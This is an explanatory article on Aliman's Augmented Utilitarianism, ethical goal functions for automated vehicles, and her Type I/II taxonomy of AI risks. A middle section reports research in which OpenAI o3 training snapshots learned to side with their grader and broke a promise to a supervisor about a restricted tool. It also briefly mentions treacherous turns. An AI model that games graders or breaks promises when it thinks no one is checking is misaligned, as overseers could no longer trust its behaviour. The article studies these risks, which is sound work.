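# Nadisha-Marie Aliman's Augmented Utilitarianism and AGI safety proposals

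## Aliman's career and her separation of goals from problem-solving

Nadisha-Marie Aliman is a computer scientist who works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from harming people, accidentally or intentionally. Her papers range from automated cars to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could handle as wide a range of problems as people do. In nearly all of them, she proposes a conceptual framework and argues for it. Her best-known framework, Augmented Utilitarianism (2019), is a method for a society to describe the values it wants AI systems to follow, then test and revise that description. In later work she classified AI failures and proposed ways to protect science and public knowledge from AI-made deception.

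Augmented Utilitarianism assumes that people can decide what goals a machine should have separately from making it good at achieving them. Aliman and three co-authors argued for this simpler idea in the same year. If it is wrong, a society could write excellent goals and still have no way to put them into a machine.

### Education, collaborators and present position

On her website, Aliman lists a bachelor's degree in computational linguistics from Saarland University (2017), a master's from the University of Stuttgart (2018) and a doctorate in computer science from Utrecht University (2019 to 2020). At Stuttgart she focused on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed by an attacker to make a model err, and she regularly assumes an attacker in her later work too. A 2020 speaker's biography on the conference platform Underline dates her thesis defence to the end of that year,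 and the bibliographic entry *Nadisha-Marie Aliman* also dates the thesis to 2020.

Her doctoral supervisors were Peter Werkhoven and Judith Masthoff. She did the research jointly with TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, where Werkhoven also worked. Her most frequent co-author, Leon Kester, is based at TNO, and his earlier papers were on networks of mobile sensors and safe gaps between vehicles. Some of the joint work's engineering style probably comes from there. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, co-wrote the 2019 paper on goals and problem-solving and, with Aliman, Elands and five others, *Error-Correction for AI Safety* (2020).

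Her current position is less clear. Utrecht University still lists her on its research portal, but without a post, and the latest item there is a May 2025 chapter she wrote with Kester and Bart Wernaart. Her website, which has a 2026 copyright notice, lists no employer and puts some of her writing under "Independent Scientist & Philosopher".

### What can go wrong with a stated goal

A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, which an AI system then tries to maximise. Using one safely requires solving two problems, value alignment and control. In its notice of Aliman's PhD defence, Utrecht University describes the value alignment problem as how to build AI systems that fit human ethical values, and the control problem as how to build ones that will not harm humans. In Aliman's work, control also includes people's ability to steer the system. A system may have bad goals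 even if people can stop it at any moment, and it may resist correction even if its goals are good.

The classic failure of a stated goal is perverse instantiation, in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its makers would abhor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is the goal "make us smile", which a capable enough machine could achieve by paralysing human facial muscles into permanent grins. Forbidding interference with the muscles does not help much, since the machine could stimulate the part of the brain that moves them. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm considered giving an AI our own goals before it outgrows our control, but found that it is difficult to specify what we want.

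### Two axes and who answers for each

Aliman and her co-authors build on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis of 2012, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a system intelligent enough to run a national power grid might aim to keep the power on or to shut it off. Stuart Armstrong, who defended the thesis at length, thought the word "intelligence" had too many connotations. In *Arguing orthogonality published form*, he suggested terms such as efficiency or the ability to solve problems instead.

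People usually cite the orthogonality thesis as a warning that making a machine more capable will not by itself make it kind. In *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems*, a paper for the AGI 2019 conference, Aliman, Kester and colleagues used it as the basis for a division of labour. They placed a system on two axes, its problem-solving ability and the ethical ability it exhibits, and measured the second by human values that people have encoded as quantities. Bostrom's second axis only records which goal a system has, whereas theirs runs from less to more ethical and therefore requires a standard that somebody has already written.

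Because the axes are independent, different people can be responsible for each. In *Telling autonomous systems what to do* (2018), Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx gave computer scientists the task of building machines that cope with failures and surprises. They gave humans the new role of supplying goal functions, which contain rules, norms, constraints and moral values and set the utility of every possible outcome of a machine's actions. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), Aliman and Kester specified that society, or a body that represents it, writes the function with the help of science and technology. They call the result an ethical goal function. In *Governing Ethical and Effective Behaviour of Intelligent Systems* (2019), a TNO team that included Kester also proposed a goal function for military use, as part of a framework for human control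 of autonomous weapons.

The textbook formula for a machine that maximises utility makes the split easy to see. Such a machine picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

Here *s* ranges over the possible outcomes, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of each outcome if the machine takes action *a*, and U(*s*) is the number the goal function assigns to that outcome. Engineers are responsible for the probabilities and the search through possible actions, while society is responsible for U.

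In an invented example, a car must either brake hard, with a 10% chance of a minor injury to its passenger, or swerve, with an estimated 1% chance of a serious injury to a pedestrian. If the goal function sets a minor injury at −10 and a serious one at −200, braking scores −1 and swerving −2, so the car brakes. If the serious injury is set at −50 instead, swerving scores −0.5 and the car swerves, even though the engineers have changed nothing. Both versions rank a serious injury as worse than a minor one but lead to different actions, which is why Aliman and Kester want the function to be cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the numbers count and not only their order.

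Separating goals from problem-solving also makes it possible to tell who is responsible for a failure, which is the promised "disentanglement of responsibilities". Suppose that, under the second set of numbers, the true risk to the pedestrian was 10% and the sensors underestimated it. Swerving then really scored −5, and the engineers are to blame. If the estimate was right and the public is still appalled, the weights are wrong, and whoever wrote the function has to answer for it and fix it. In *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations* (2019), Aliman and Kester expected this separation to lead to a socio-technological feedback-loop in which society sets goals for AI, observes the results (partly in simulations before deployment) and corrects the goals.

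Ethical goal functions raise two difficulties. Werkhoven and his co-authors rejected the idea of giving machines a procedure for every situation, because the number of combinations of situation and action would explode. A function avoids this by computing a score from a few features, such as injuries and delay, so it covers cases nobody listed. Some of those are cases nobody thought about, and this is where perverse instantiation arises. The second difficulty is who has the authority to set the goals. Aliman and colleagues describe ethical goal functions as "ideally encoding what humans should want", but a parliament, an expert panel and an opinion poll would each produce different numbers for what humans should want, and the independence of the two axes gives no basis for choosing between them. Aliman and Kester (2022) present Augmented Utilitarianism more neutrally, as a meta-ethical framework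 for encoding the norms people hold.

### "Self-aware" without consciousness

The 2019 paper also describes a class of "self-aware" systems that could reliably keep to a goal function. Werkhoven and colleagues use the term for two abilities, self-assessment and self-management, rather than for consciousness. Aliman and Kester had spelled these out for AGI in 2018. Self-assessment means that the system determines for itself how well its functions perform with respect to its goals, from its physical parts to its internal reasoning and its resources. Self-management means that it adapts its behaviour accordingly. Aliman and Kester also required that the system be able to report its findings and choices to designated people. A car that detects a dirty camera, slows down because its visual range is reduced, and tells its passenger why would show all of this in a modest way.

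Aliman and Kester hoped for systems that people could inspect and question, and that could react in time when humans could not. As safeguards, they proposed that an outside "red team" attack the deployed system to find its weaknesses, and that automatic tests raise an alarm if its cognitive ability rose unexpectedly. Developers must be able to say what they value before they can encode it, so Aliman and Kester also proposed training them to counter cognitive bias and, more speculatively, using technology to enhance their thinking.

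They said clearly that self-awareness in this sense does not solve the alignment problem. Under their definition, the system measures its performance against its goals, so a machine meant to make people smile could paralyse every human face into a grin and judge that it was working very well. The definition also includes the ability to report on itself, but gives no reason to think the reports will be true.

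### Can people write the goals separately?

The scheme assumes that a goal and the system pursuing it are separate parts. The orthogonality thesis, at least as its careful defenders state it, does not establish this. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) declined to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely "in any dynamical sense". He defended only the claim that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist, and he excluded goals so unwieldy that the agent would need, say, five years for each check. Knowing that a capable and ethical machine could exist is not enough for an engineer to build one, or to predict whether changing an existing machine's goal would succeed. The exclusion also matters in practice, because a self-driving car has a fraction of a second to evaluate its goal function.

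In a planner that follows the formula above, the separation is real because an engineer can replace U and leave the rest alone. But today's leading AI models are large neural networks that acquire their dispositions in training, and nobody can locate U inside one. One suggestion in *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and its discussion is that such models have a limited kind of orthogonality. They can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, roughly any goal a human might have, and this holds best before developers add training that rewards outcomes.

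That later stage is reinforcement learning (RL). An automatic grader scores the model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The grader is the nearest thing these systems have to a written goal function, so what a model learns from it matters a good deal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether a model had learned the intended objective or how to get high scores from its grader. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish the two, because the model behaves the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

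The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the two conflict. They took two copies of one model and trained each further on invented documents, written like news articles or textbooks. One copy learned from them that the grader rewards a certain feature *f* while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the copies then show the feature:

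grader gap = rate of *f* (grader prefers *f*) − rate of *f* (grader prefers the opposite)

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The team trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model may distrust them if they appear in its prompt, or recognise them as a test.

They applied this to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 evaluations of trivial coding choices, such as which of two ways to write a loop, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as RL went on, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. In a more telling test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. Højmark and colleagues report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief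 Updates* (2026) that a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

The method also worked on models whose leanings the team knew. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each copy favoured the authority it had learned to flatter. The o3 result is limited because the snapshots are not the model that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. On the early snapshot, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because they made honesty more prominent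 regardless of what they said about the grader.

The finding is awkward for Aliman's scheme. Suppose a society wrote a good ethical goal function and a company used it as the grader. The trained model might score superbly and still have learned only to satisfy the grader. Nothing would then keep its conduct good when it detected no grader, and its test scores would not reveal the problem. In a sense, the experiment does show that behaviour can be adjusted from outside, since changing the model's beliefs about its grader shifted its honesty by 78 points. But that effect depends on deference to a judge, and it lasts only while the judge seems to be present and to matter.

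A defender of Aliman would probably reply that this supports her approach, since she and Kester contrast writing goals explicitly with reinforcement learning and with methods that infer values from human behaviour. On this view, if trained networks absorb the wrong goal from a good grader, designers should choose an architecture that keeps the goal outside the network, where people can read and edit it. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but the most capable general systems are trained networks, and nobody has built one of comparable breadth around an explicit utility function. In a half-way design, a trained model could propose actions and a written function could score them, but the goal would stay legible only until somebody trained the model on those scores, which would make the function a grader again. Even a pure planner has to learn what counts as a pedestrian or an injury before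 it can apply U, and an attacker who fools that learned perception changes what the machine in effect pursues.

The reply is strongest where the relevant outcomes are few and people can name them, as in driving. Gros, Kester and colleagues have since built a function of this kind for automated vehicles in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025). Gros also applied Augmented Utilitarianism to these vehicles in a Utrecht dissertation, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (2026).

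Aliman had used the same case in her dissertation, *Hybrid Cognitive-Affective Strategies for AI Safety*, which takes autonomous vehicles as its example for the control of existing AI. Utrecht University calls the thesis "theoretical and analytical". She draws on several disciplines to argue for her strategies but does not test them by experiment. "Hybrid" means that she treats people and machines as one system, and "cognitive-affective" refers to the role of emotion in all human thinking. She approaches safety much as a security engineer would, trying to foresee failures and attacks and correcting those that still occur. She groups her proposals into ten clusters. Four are the ideas already described: the separation of responsibilities, the feedback-loop, AI self-awareness, and ethical goal functions together with Augmented Utilitarianism. The others are international goals for AI; safety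 research and education across disciplines; the use of emotional and social information, including how people perceive the two parties to a moral act; security measures, with research on adversarial examples; virtual reality; and research on augmenting creativity by artificial means. She also claims that value alignment and control trade off against each other, which she calls the AI safety paradox.

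## How Augmented Utilitarianism scores and compares actions

Augmented Utilitarianism (AU) is Aliman and Kester's proposal for where the numbers in an ethical goal function should come from, since the function is only as good as those numbers. They begin with goals that sound harmless but lead to disaster.

### Why a better definition of happiness is not enough

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, found two faults in the standard examples of perverse instantiation. One is a badly specified goal. A machine told to make people happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains or lobotomise everyone. Psychologists have richer measures than happiness, such as PERMA, which covers positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement, and a lobotomised population would score poorly on it.

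But even if the designers use the better measure, a machine told to "make all people flourish" could kill everyone, since the goal is met if there is nobody left who fails to flourish. Or it could carry out a secret genocide until the few people left in later generations, who know nothing about it, all flourish.

Aliman and Kester attribute "perverse" results to the perspectival fallacy of utility assignment. The people who write the utility function act as remote observers and score only the well-being of whoever is alive at the end. When they call the result "perverse", they are describing how they feel about it now, which their function leaves out. AU is meant to include that feeling in the function.

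Making total well-being the goal would be a simpler fix for part of the problem, because an empty world would score zero and the machine would gain nothing by killing everyone. The secret genocide is harder to prevent, but a designer could include each end state's history in its description and give a lower score to any world with a genocide in its past. The 2019 papers do not consider these fixes. The best reply for AU, and probably the best reason to take it seriously, is that designers must think of each fix in advance, whereas people who judge the whole event would object to the genocide without prompting.

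### Five changes to utilitarianism

In Jeremy Bentham's classical utilitarianism, an action is right if it tends to increase the happiness of those affected. Aliman and Kester keep the idea of maximising a number but make five changes. Society replaces happiness with a scientific measure of its own choosing, such as well-being. The score depends on the mental states of the people who judge. People are bad at predicting how much they will like a future event, so they may use technology such as virtual reality to experience it before they score it. Society keeps revising the scoring function and even the choice of measure, which Aliman and Kester call self-reflexivity. Finally, Augmented Utilitarianism combines the separate concerns of rival ethical theories: the agent's character (virtue ethics), the action (deontology) and the outcome (consequentialism). It also adds the "experiencer", the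 person who judges.

They call AU non-normative because society, not the framework, decides what is worth pursuing. Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, describe it as an empty scaffold that users can fill with their culture's ethics, legal rules or the UN's development goals. But AU is only partly non-normative, because somebody must still make the ethical decisions about whose mental states count and how to combine them. Some later users have also added ethical content to the framework. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, call AU non-normative but also describe it as giving priority to minimising harm.

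### Scoring a whole event

In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester use two results from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, to work out what the function must contain. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs enough different responses to handle the variety of disturbances it faces. The good regulator theorem, by Roger Conant and Ashby, holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Aliman and Kester infer that a goal function meant to respect moral intuitions must model those intuitions. If the function ignores a difference that people care about, an attacker can exploit the omission.

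Neither result shows which differences matter, so Aliman and Kester turn to psychology. According to Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality, people compare an act with a template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim, or "patient". The more clearly they see that pattern, the more immoral the act seems. In one study, the time people took to call an act immoral predicted the time they took to call it harmful. But people differ in whom they see as agent and victim, so the judgement depends on the perceiver. Aliman and Kester also take from neuroscience the view that the brain constructs moral judgements, like other mental states, from bodily sensations, sensory input and past experience.

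A classical utility function U(*s′*) scores only the resulting state *s′*. If two worlds end up alike except that a death was an accident in one and a murder in the other, they get the same score. Aliman and Kester replace it with:

Uₓ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = vₓ(mₓ((*s*, *a*, *s′*), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ))

The symbols mean:

- *x* is the person who judges.
- (*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the whole event, in which action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*.
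- Bₓ stands for the signals from the person's own body, Pₓ for past experience and Eₓ for what the senses report about the surroundings.
- mₓ gives the mental state that results when *x* considers the event under those conditions.
- vₓ turns that mental state into a number.

Opinions change, so strictly speaking the score should also depend on time. Aliman and Kester leave time out and instead have society redo the scoring at regular intervals, much as a democracy holds elections.

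The formula is more a specification than a method, because nobody can write down mₓ for a real person and the paper describes vₓ only as a scientifically determined transformation. Aliman and Kester call the formula naive and say that scoring events this way would not scale.

### From one person to a society

As a workable approximation, they propose a sum for a single domain, such as driving:

Uₜₒₜₐₗ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = Σₙ Σᵢ wₙᵢ × fₙᵢ(Cᵢ)

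Here *n* indexes the members of society and *i* indexes the factors. Each Cᵢ is a measurable factor or a cluster of related ones. The preference function fₙᵢ describes how person *n*'s approval rises as the factor improves, either in a straight line or along a curve. The weight wₙᵢ is how important the factor is to person *n*, and each person's weights add up to 1. People need to agree only on the list of factors, how to add up the scores, and a measure for checking the results. Lawmakers can impose rules as constraints, and a panel of experts may stand in for the public.

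In an invented example, a car can brake or proceed. Braking scores 0.9 for harm avoidance and 0.2 for punctuality, while proceeding scores 0.5 and 0.9. Three citizens weight the two factors differently:

| Citizen (weights for harm avoidance, punctuality) | Brake, linear | Proceed, linear | Brake, harm score squared | Proceed, harm score squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (0.8, 0.2) | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.688 | 0.380 |
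| Ben (0.6, 0.4) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.566 | 0.510 |
| Carla (0.3, 0.7) | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.383 | 0.705 |
| Total | 1.79 | 2.02 | 1.637 | 1.595 |

With linear preference functions, the car proceeds. If all three citizens square the harm-avoidance score, Ben changes sides and the car brakes, even though the weights are the same. Aliman and Kester let each person choose the curve, but few people know whether their concern for safety is linear or squared, so whoever designs the questionnaire may end up choosing for them.

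Summing people's scores also relies on the assumption that 0.1 for Anna counts as much as 0.1 for Carla. The paper does not defend this assumption, but it compares the procedure to a vote in which everyone has the same amount to distribute. Such a vote is fair in that everyone has an equal say, but the total doesn't measure how much is at stake for each person, so Carla has no more say if she is rushing a relative to hospital than someone who is late for lunch.

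A larger problem is that Bₓ, Pₓ and Eₓ are no longer included, so weights chosen in advance replace each person's reaction to the event itself. In the genocide case, nobody would be asked about the genocide, and the plan could score well if no factor on the list reflected it. This comes close to repeating the perspectival fallacy. Aliman and Kester could answer that the list may include emotional and cultural factors, and that regular revision will expose what it misses. That answer is reasonable for traffic delays, but it fails for irreversible harm.

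### Rehearsing the future

Preemptive simulations, which Aliman and Kester proposed in their 2019 article in the journal *Delphi*, restore some of the lost detail. Before deployment, people experience a possible future event as a film, an audio story or, later, in virtual or augmented reality. Researchers record how pleasant or unpleasant each person feels from moment to moment. Aliman and Kester then add up the feelings:

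Simulated utility of (*s*, *a*, *s′*) ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(*t*) d*t*

Iₙ(*t*) is how good person *n* feels at time *t*, and the integral runs from the start of the simulation to its end, so the result depends on the simulation's length. For example, ten minutes at +1 would score 10 per viewer, while two minutes at +4 would score only 8. Researchers could avoid this by making all simulations equally long or by taking averages. The gap between pleasure and approval is harder to deal with. A film of a dangerous rescue may be painful to watch even if every viewer thinks the rescue was right. The paper discusses neither problem.

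These results are used in the socio-technological feedback-loop. Society agrees in advance on a measure of success, such as satisfaction with the system or well-being, and checks the goal function against it after deployment. In Aliman and Kester's 2022 version, the loop connects the legislature, the organisation operating the system, the system itself and its environment. The system also explains its choices by describing what it would have done in other circumstances, and courts could later use records of these explanations.

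Aliman and Kester justify constant revision by "epistemic dizziness", their name for the fact that one could always be wrong. They also admit that any fixed formula is limited because it picks from options known beforehand, while people facing a moral problem often invent a new one. As a partial remedy, they suggest letting goal functions with rival values compete in simulations, where people might discover values they had not considered.

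A score that depends on mental states creates another risk, because a system could raise it by changing the judges instead of its own behaviour. Aliman and Kester welcomed a benign form of this in 2019, when they proposed well-being for everyone as a high-level goal, partly because people who all live well might come to judge alike, which would make their intuitions easier to satisfy. They did not discuss manipulation. Their best defence would be that today's judges score the whole event, including any tampering with their minds, and would score such tampering very badly. But this defence works for only one version of the function, because the next version comes from people the system has been influencing since the last one, and they may not notice a slow change in their own tastes.

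### Population ethics

Aliman and Kester claim a further advantage in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Total utilitarianism multiplies the number of people by their average welfare, so it can rank a very large population with barely acceptable lives above a smaller one with excellent lives. Suppose population A has about 10 billion people with excellent lives, and population Z has about 10 trillion people with barely acceptable lives. If, for illustration, each life in A is worth 100 units and each life in Z is worth 1, A scores 1 trillion and Z scores 10 trillion. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Gustaf Arrhenius later proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy a certain set of ethical conditions together, and Peter Eckersley argued in 2018 that this makes conventional utility functions a safety risk.

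Aliman and Kester treat "repugnant" like "perverse", as a word that expresses a present feeling the ranking left out. People in a small, prosperous world like A would hate a policy that led to Z, but people already in a world like Z might also hate one that led to A, since it could involve mass death. They think the theorem does not apply to rankings that take the judges' mental states into account.

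This response avoids the theorem by going outside the cases it covers. Philosophers who compare populations A and Z are not usually asking about getting from one to the other by killing people. If we fix one judge and one starting point, AU again ranks the populations that could follow. As long as the judge can rank all the populations the theorem covers, that ranking must violate at least one of Arrhenius's conditions. The best defense of AU is that it is meant to give a ranking that the present society can accept, not one for every judge and every age. But philosophers chose those conditions because people find them compelling, so the present society may well object to whichever condition its ranking violates.

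Eckersley's solution was to build uncertainty about values into the function. Aliman and Kester accept this as a heuristic, provided that the machine asks a person when it is uncertain instead of choosing at random.

### Experiments with automated vehicles

Driving is a natural place to try AU. Gros and colleagues (2024) proposed a hybrid system in which neural networks recognise objects and an explicit goal function guides the choice of action, though their paper reports no experiment. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) also discusses ethical goal functions as an option. Once legislators had enacted such a function, a car could use it to set its speed or decide whether it may mount the pavement, and its record might help settle liability claims.

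The Utrecht and TNO team then published three experiments in 2025, all with people recruited on campus. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) asked 100 participants to rate from 1 to 5 how relevant factors such as physical harm were in ordinary traffic scenes and in critical ones, which had a high chance of harm. The average rating for protecting the car itself fell from 3.80 in ordinary scenes to 2.01 in critical ones, while the rating for physical harm rose from 3.91 to 4.61. A single fixed set of weights would therefore fit these ratings badly. Only about half the participants thought the list of factors was complete, and the team added environmental harm and energy efficiency.

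The second experiment tested whether the way a scene is presented changes people's answers. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed schematic drawings to 103 people and 3D animations to 101 others. In ordinary scenes, the animation group cared less about protecting the car (3.11 against 3.81) and was worse at recognising the scenes as non-critical (50% against 60%). The team concluded that animation makes people more utilitarian, although the two formats differed in many ways and the groups took part about a year apart.

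Aliman and Kester wanted immersive technology to remove bias, but here a more immersive format made safe scenes look dangerous and pushed people towards judging by outcomes, the habit AU was meant to correct. Gros and colleagues also avoided virtual reality because they wanted detached observers. Detachment is a reasonable way to get impartial answers, but AU is meant to include the evaluators' own first-person reactions in the score. In *Perceptions of moral dilemmas in a virtual reality car simulation*, participants were distressed when a car chose its victim by occupation, body size or gender, and most would have preferred a random choice. Gros and colleagues' participants also disliked choosing by social status, but they rated a lottery only 2.39 out of 5 in critical scenes. The two studies asked different questions, so the comparison is loose.

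In the third experiment, Gros and colleagues fitted an ethical goal function to people's choices. They recruited 89 participants and analysed the responses of 87. In each of 24 dilemmas, participants chose one of two actions for the car, or neither. The options varied in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's stage of life, legality and environmental harm. The resulting function first compares physical harm. If one action falls in a lower band (none or minor, as against serious or fatal), the car takes it. If both fall in the same band, the function compares weighted sums of the six factors, with a separate set of weights for each band.

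It correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions in data held back from the fitting, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between participants was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues attribute the low agreement to real moral disagreement, since the participants passed attention checks and seemed engaged.

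The result shows that a team can estimate a goal function from data, which nobody had done for AU before. But the function is simpler than the one the 2019 papers describe. It pools all the participants' choices into shared weights, whereas the 2019 sum gives each person their own. This difference matters because the participants agreed so little. Some also said that a victim's responsibility mattered less to them if the victim was a child, which a plain sum of separate factors cannot express. Gros and colleagues list both individual differences and such interactions as future work. They took the rule about physical harm from a pilot study, and they do not mention that the main experiment never tested it. No dilemma in that experiment offered a choice between the two bands.

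They next plan to show people the function's decisions in simulations, together with the reasons, and ask whether they find the decisions acceptable. This would complete the feedback loop for this function for the first time. In her 2026 dissertation, Gros says only that the factors "might be incorporated" into a hybrid AI system.

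## Two classes of AI system and a record of their failures

An ethical goal function suits a machine that takes its goals from people. In *Error-Correction for AI Safety*, Aliman and colleagues called such machines Type I systems and distinguished them from hypothetical Type II systems, which would form their own ideas about what to do. They argued that each type needs its own approach to safety. The AI safety paradox, the claim that control and value alignment trade off against each other, depends on this distinction.

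### Type I and Type II systems

In the conference paper, a Type II system is one that can construct counterfactual hypotheses, which are ideas about what could happen, what could have happened and why, including what the system itself could do or could have done. Every other system is Type I. Aliman's dissertation and *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) instead define Type II systems as those that can consciously create and understand explanatory knowledge. People are Type II under both definitions, and the authors placed all existing AI in Type I.

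The change of wording matters more now than it did in 2020. A current language model can write a competent account of why a bridge collapsed and what would have saved it, which at least looks like a counterfactual hypothesis. Aliman and her co-authors assumed that anything able to do this would also be conscious, and cited the neuroscientist Karl Friston's suggestion that a being without consciousness could not entertain thought experiments. Language models write thought experiments on request, so either they are conscious or writing a thought experiment is not the same as entertaining one. The later definition avoids this problem by requiring consciousness, but then no output can show which class a system belongs to.

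Intelligence does not determine a system's type either, since a superintelligent machine could be Type I. Consciousness alone does not determine it, since the observatory paper puts non-human mammals in Type I. Its authors think a conscious Type I machine would need protection similar to animal rights.

### Four main risks

Yampolskiy had published a taxonomy in 2016 that sorts dangerous AI by cause and by whether the danger arises before or after deployment. Aliman and colleagues adapted it. These are the four main risks for Type I systems:

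| Risk | Cause | Timing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | Malice | Before deployment | A criminal builds a drone that selects and kills people |
| Ib | Malice | After deployment | An attacker feeds a self-driving car inputs that make it misread the road |
| Ic | Mistake | Before deployment | Developers train face recognition on too few faces from some groups, and it misidentifies them |
| Id | Mistake | After deployment | Face recognition fails because people start wearing masks |

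They also list AI of unknown origin (Ie) and hardware accidents such as a flipped bit (If). Type II systems get four more categories because they could themselves cause harm, on purpose or by mistake.

Aliman and colleagues agree with Yampolskiy that Ia is the most important. A malicious designer has full access to the system, faces few restrictions, and can build in many of the other dangers. Sometimes reversing the sign of the objective function is enough. In the earlier driving example, a serious injury would then score +200 instead of −200.

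The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned about superintelligent systems that operate worldwide with badly chosen objectives. Aliman and her co-authors worry more about such systems if someone chose the objectives to do harm. They are probably right when the systems are equally capable, because a saboteur can deliberately look for the worst objective. But ranking the risks also requires estimating how often each occurs, which they don't do, and careless designers are surely more common than malicious ones.

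In a "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to betray its makers. The taxonomy defines Type I systems as incapable of betrayal, so it classifies an apparent betrayal by one as a design mistake (Ic). Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources. The taxonomy classifies this as a design mistake too, on the ground that the developers must have equipped the system with the necessary reasoning. This keeps responsibility with people, as intended, but it fits trained networks less well. Nobody deliberately equipped OpenAI's o3 snapshots to break promises when they expected a grader to reward it, and calling the result a design mistake gives a developer no way to find the mistake.

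### Where new ideas come from

Whether anyone could control a Type II machine depends partly on how new knowledge arises. The philosopher Karl Popper held that people do not derive theories from observations. They guess, then criticise the guesses and discard those that fail. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, applies this to AI. Deutsch, a physicist, objects to the idea that thinking could consist of Bayesian updating, in which evidence *E* changes the probability of a hypothesis *H*:

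P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

The formula needs a prior probability, P(*H*), for each hypothesis. A detective with three suspects can use it to shift suspicion among them, but not to come up with a fourth. Deutsch argues that thinking of a new hypothesis requires creativity.

An AGI in Deutsch's sense has no fixed criterion of success, because it revises its objectives as it revises its other ideas. He concludes that developers cannot create one by training a program to pass a test, and that nobody could prove in advance what it will never think. He compares making an AGI to raising a child and wants AGIs to have full human rights. In an earlier essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he wrote that AGI must be possible but that research had made "no progress whatever" towards it in six decades.

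The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied that the real obstacles were hardware, funding and the difficulty of integrating the parts, and that Deutsch's view would dramatically slow progress if it were widely adopted. Goertzel and Yampolskiy were among the editors of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), the proceedings that included the paper on Type I and Type II AI.

Aliman and colleagues take a middle position. They accept Popper's account as a guide to doing science but not as a full description of the brain, which works largely unconsciously. They also reject his view that creativity is blind variation followed by selection, as in biological evolution. People usually have some notion of what a solution would look like, and this "task goal" steers their guesses. Psychologists call the degree of steering "sightedness". Aliman and colleagues argue that even a brain that works by Bayesian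 prediction could be creative if it had a task goal. They decline to predict which discipline will produce a Type II machine, but they agree with Deutsch that it would deserve rights similar to ours, and they are confident that Goertzel would agree.

This answers only part of Deutsch's objection. A task goal narrows the detective's search for a fourth suspect, but the goal is itself a guess, and the authors say little about where a wholly new goal comes from. On the practical question, progress since 2020 supports Goertzel's view. AI has advanced enormously through more computing power, money and engineering, largely by training against testable objectives, and without a breakthrough in philosophy. Deutsch could still reply that nobody has built what he means by an AGI.

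### Making people and machines more creative

Defenders need new ideas too if attackers keep inventing, and people may be able to improve their creativity if it is partly steered. *Artificial Creativity Augmentation*, a paper by Aliman and Kester at the same conference, explores this possibility. In their model, a person defines a problem, retrieves loosely related memories and recombines them. A stricter evaluation may follow, which can lead to another attempt or a new goal. Steering is strongest in deliberate thought, moderate when an idea incubates unconsciously, and absent in "flow", such as jazz improvisation.

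To judge the results, they adopt a definition by Tsao and colleagues, under which the most creative ideas are those that experts expected to be useless but a test showed to be useful. The standard example is Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. In this account, what people learn from an idea depends on the square of their surprise at its usefulness, so they learn far more from one big surprise than from several small ones.

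Aliman and Kester list seven ways to make people more creative:

- encouraging criticism and contrary thinking;
- training people to find many solutions to a problem;
- altering waking consciousness, by anything from an undemanding distraction to psychedelics;
- active forgetting, which the brain does during REM sleep;
- frequent practice;
- electrical brain stimulation;
- extending the senses, for example with virtual reality.

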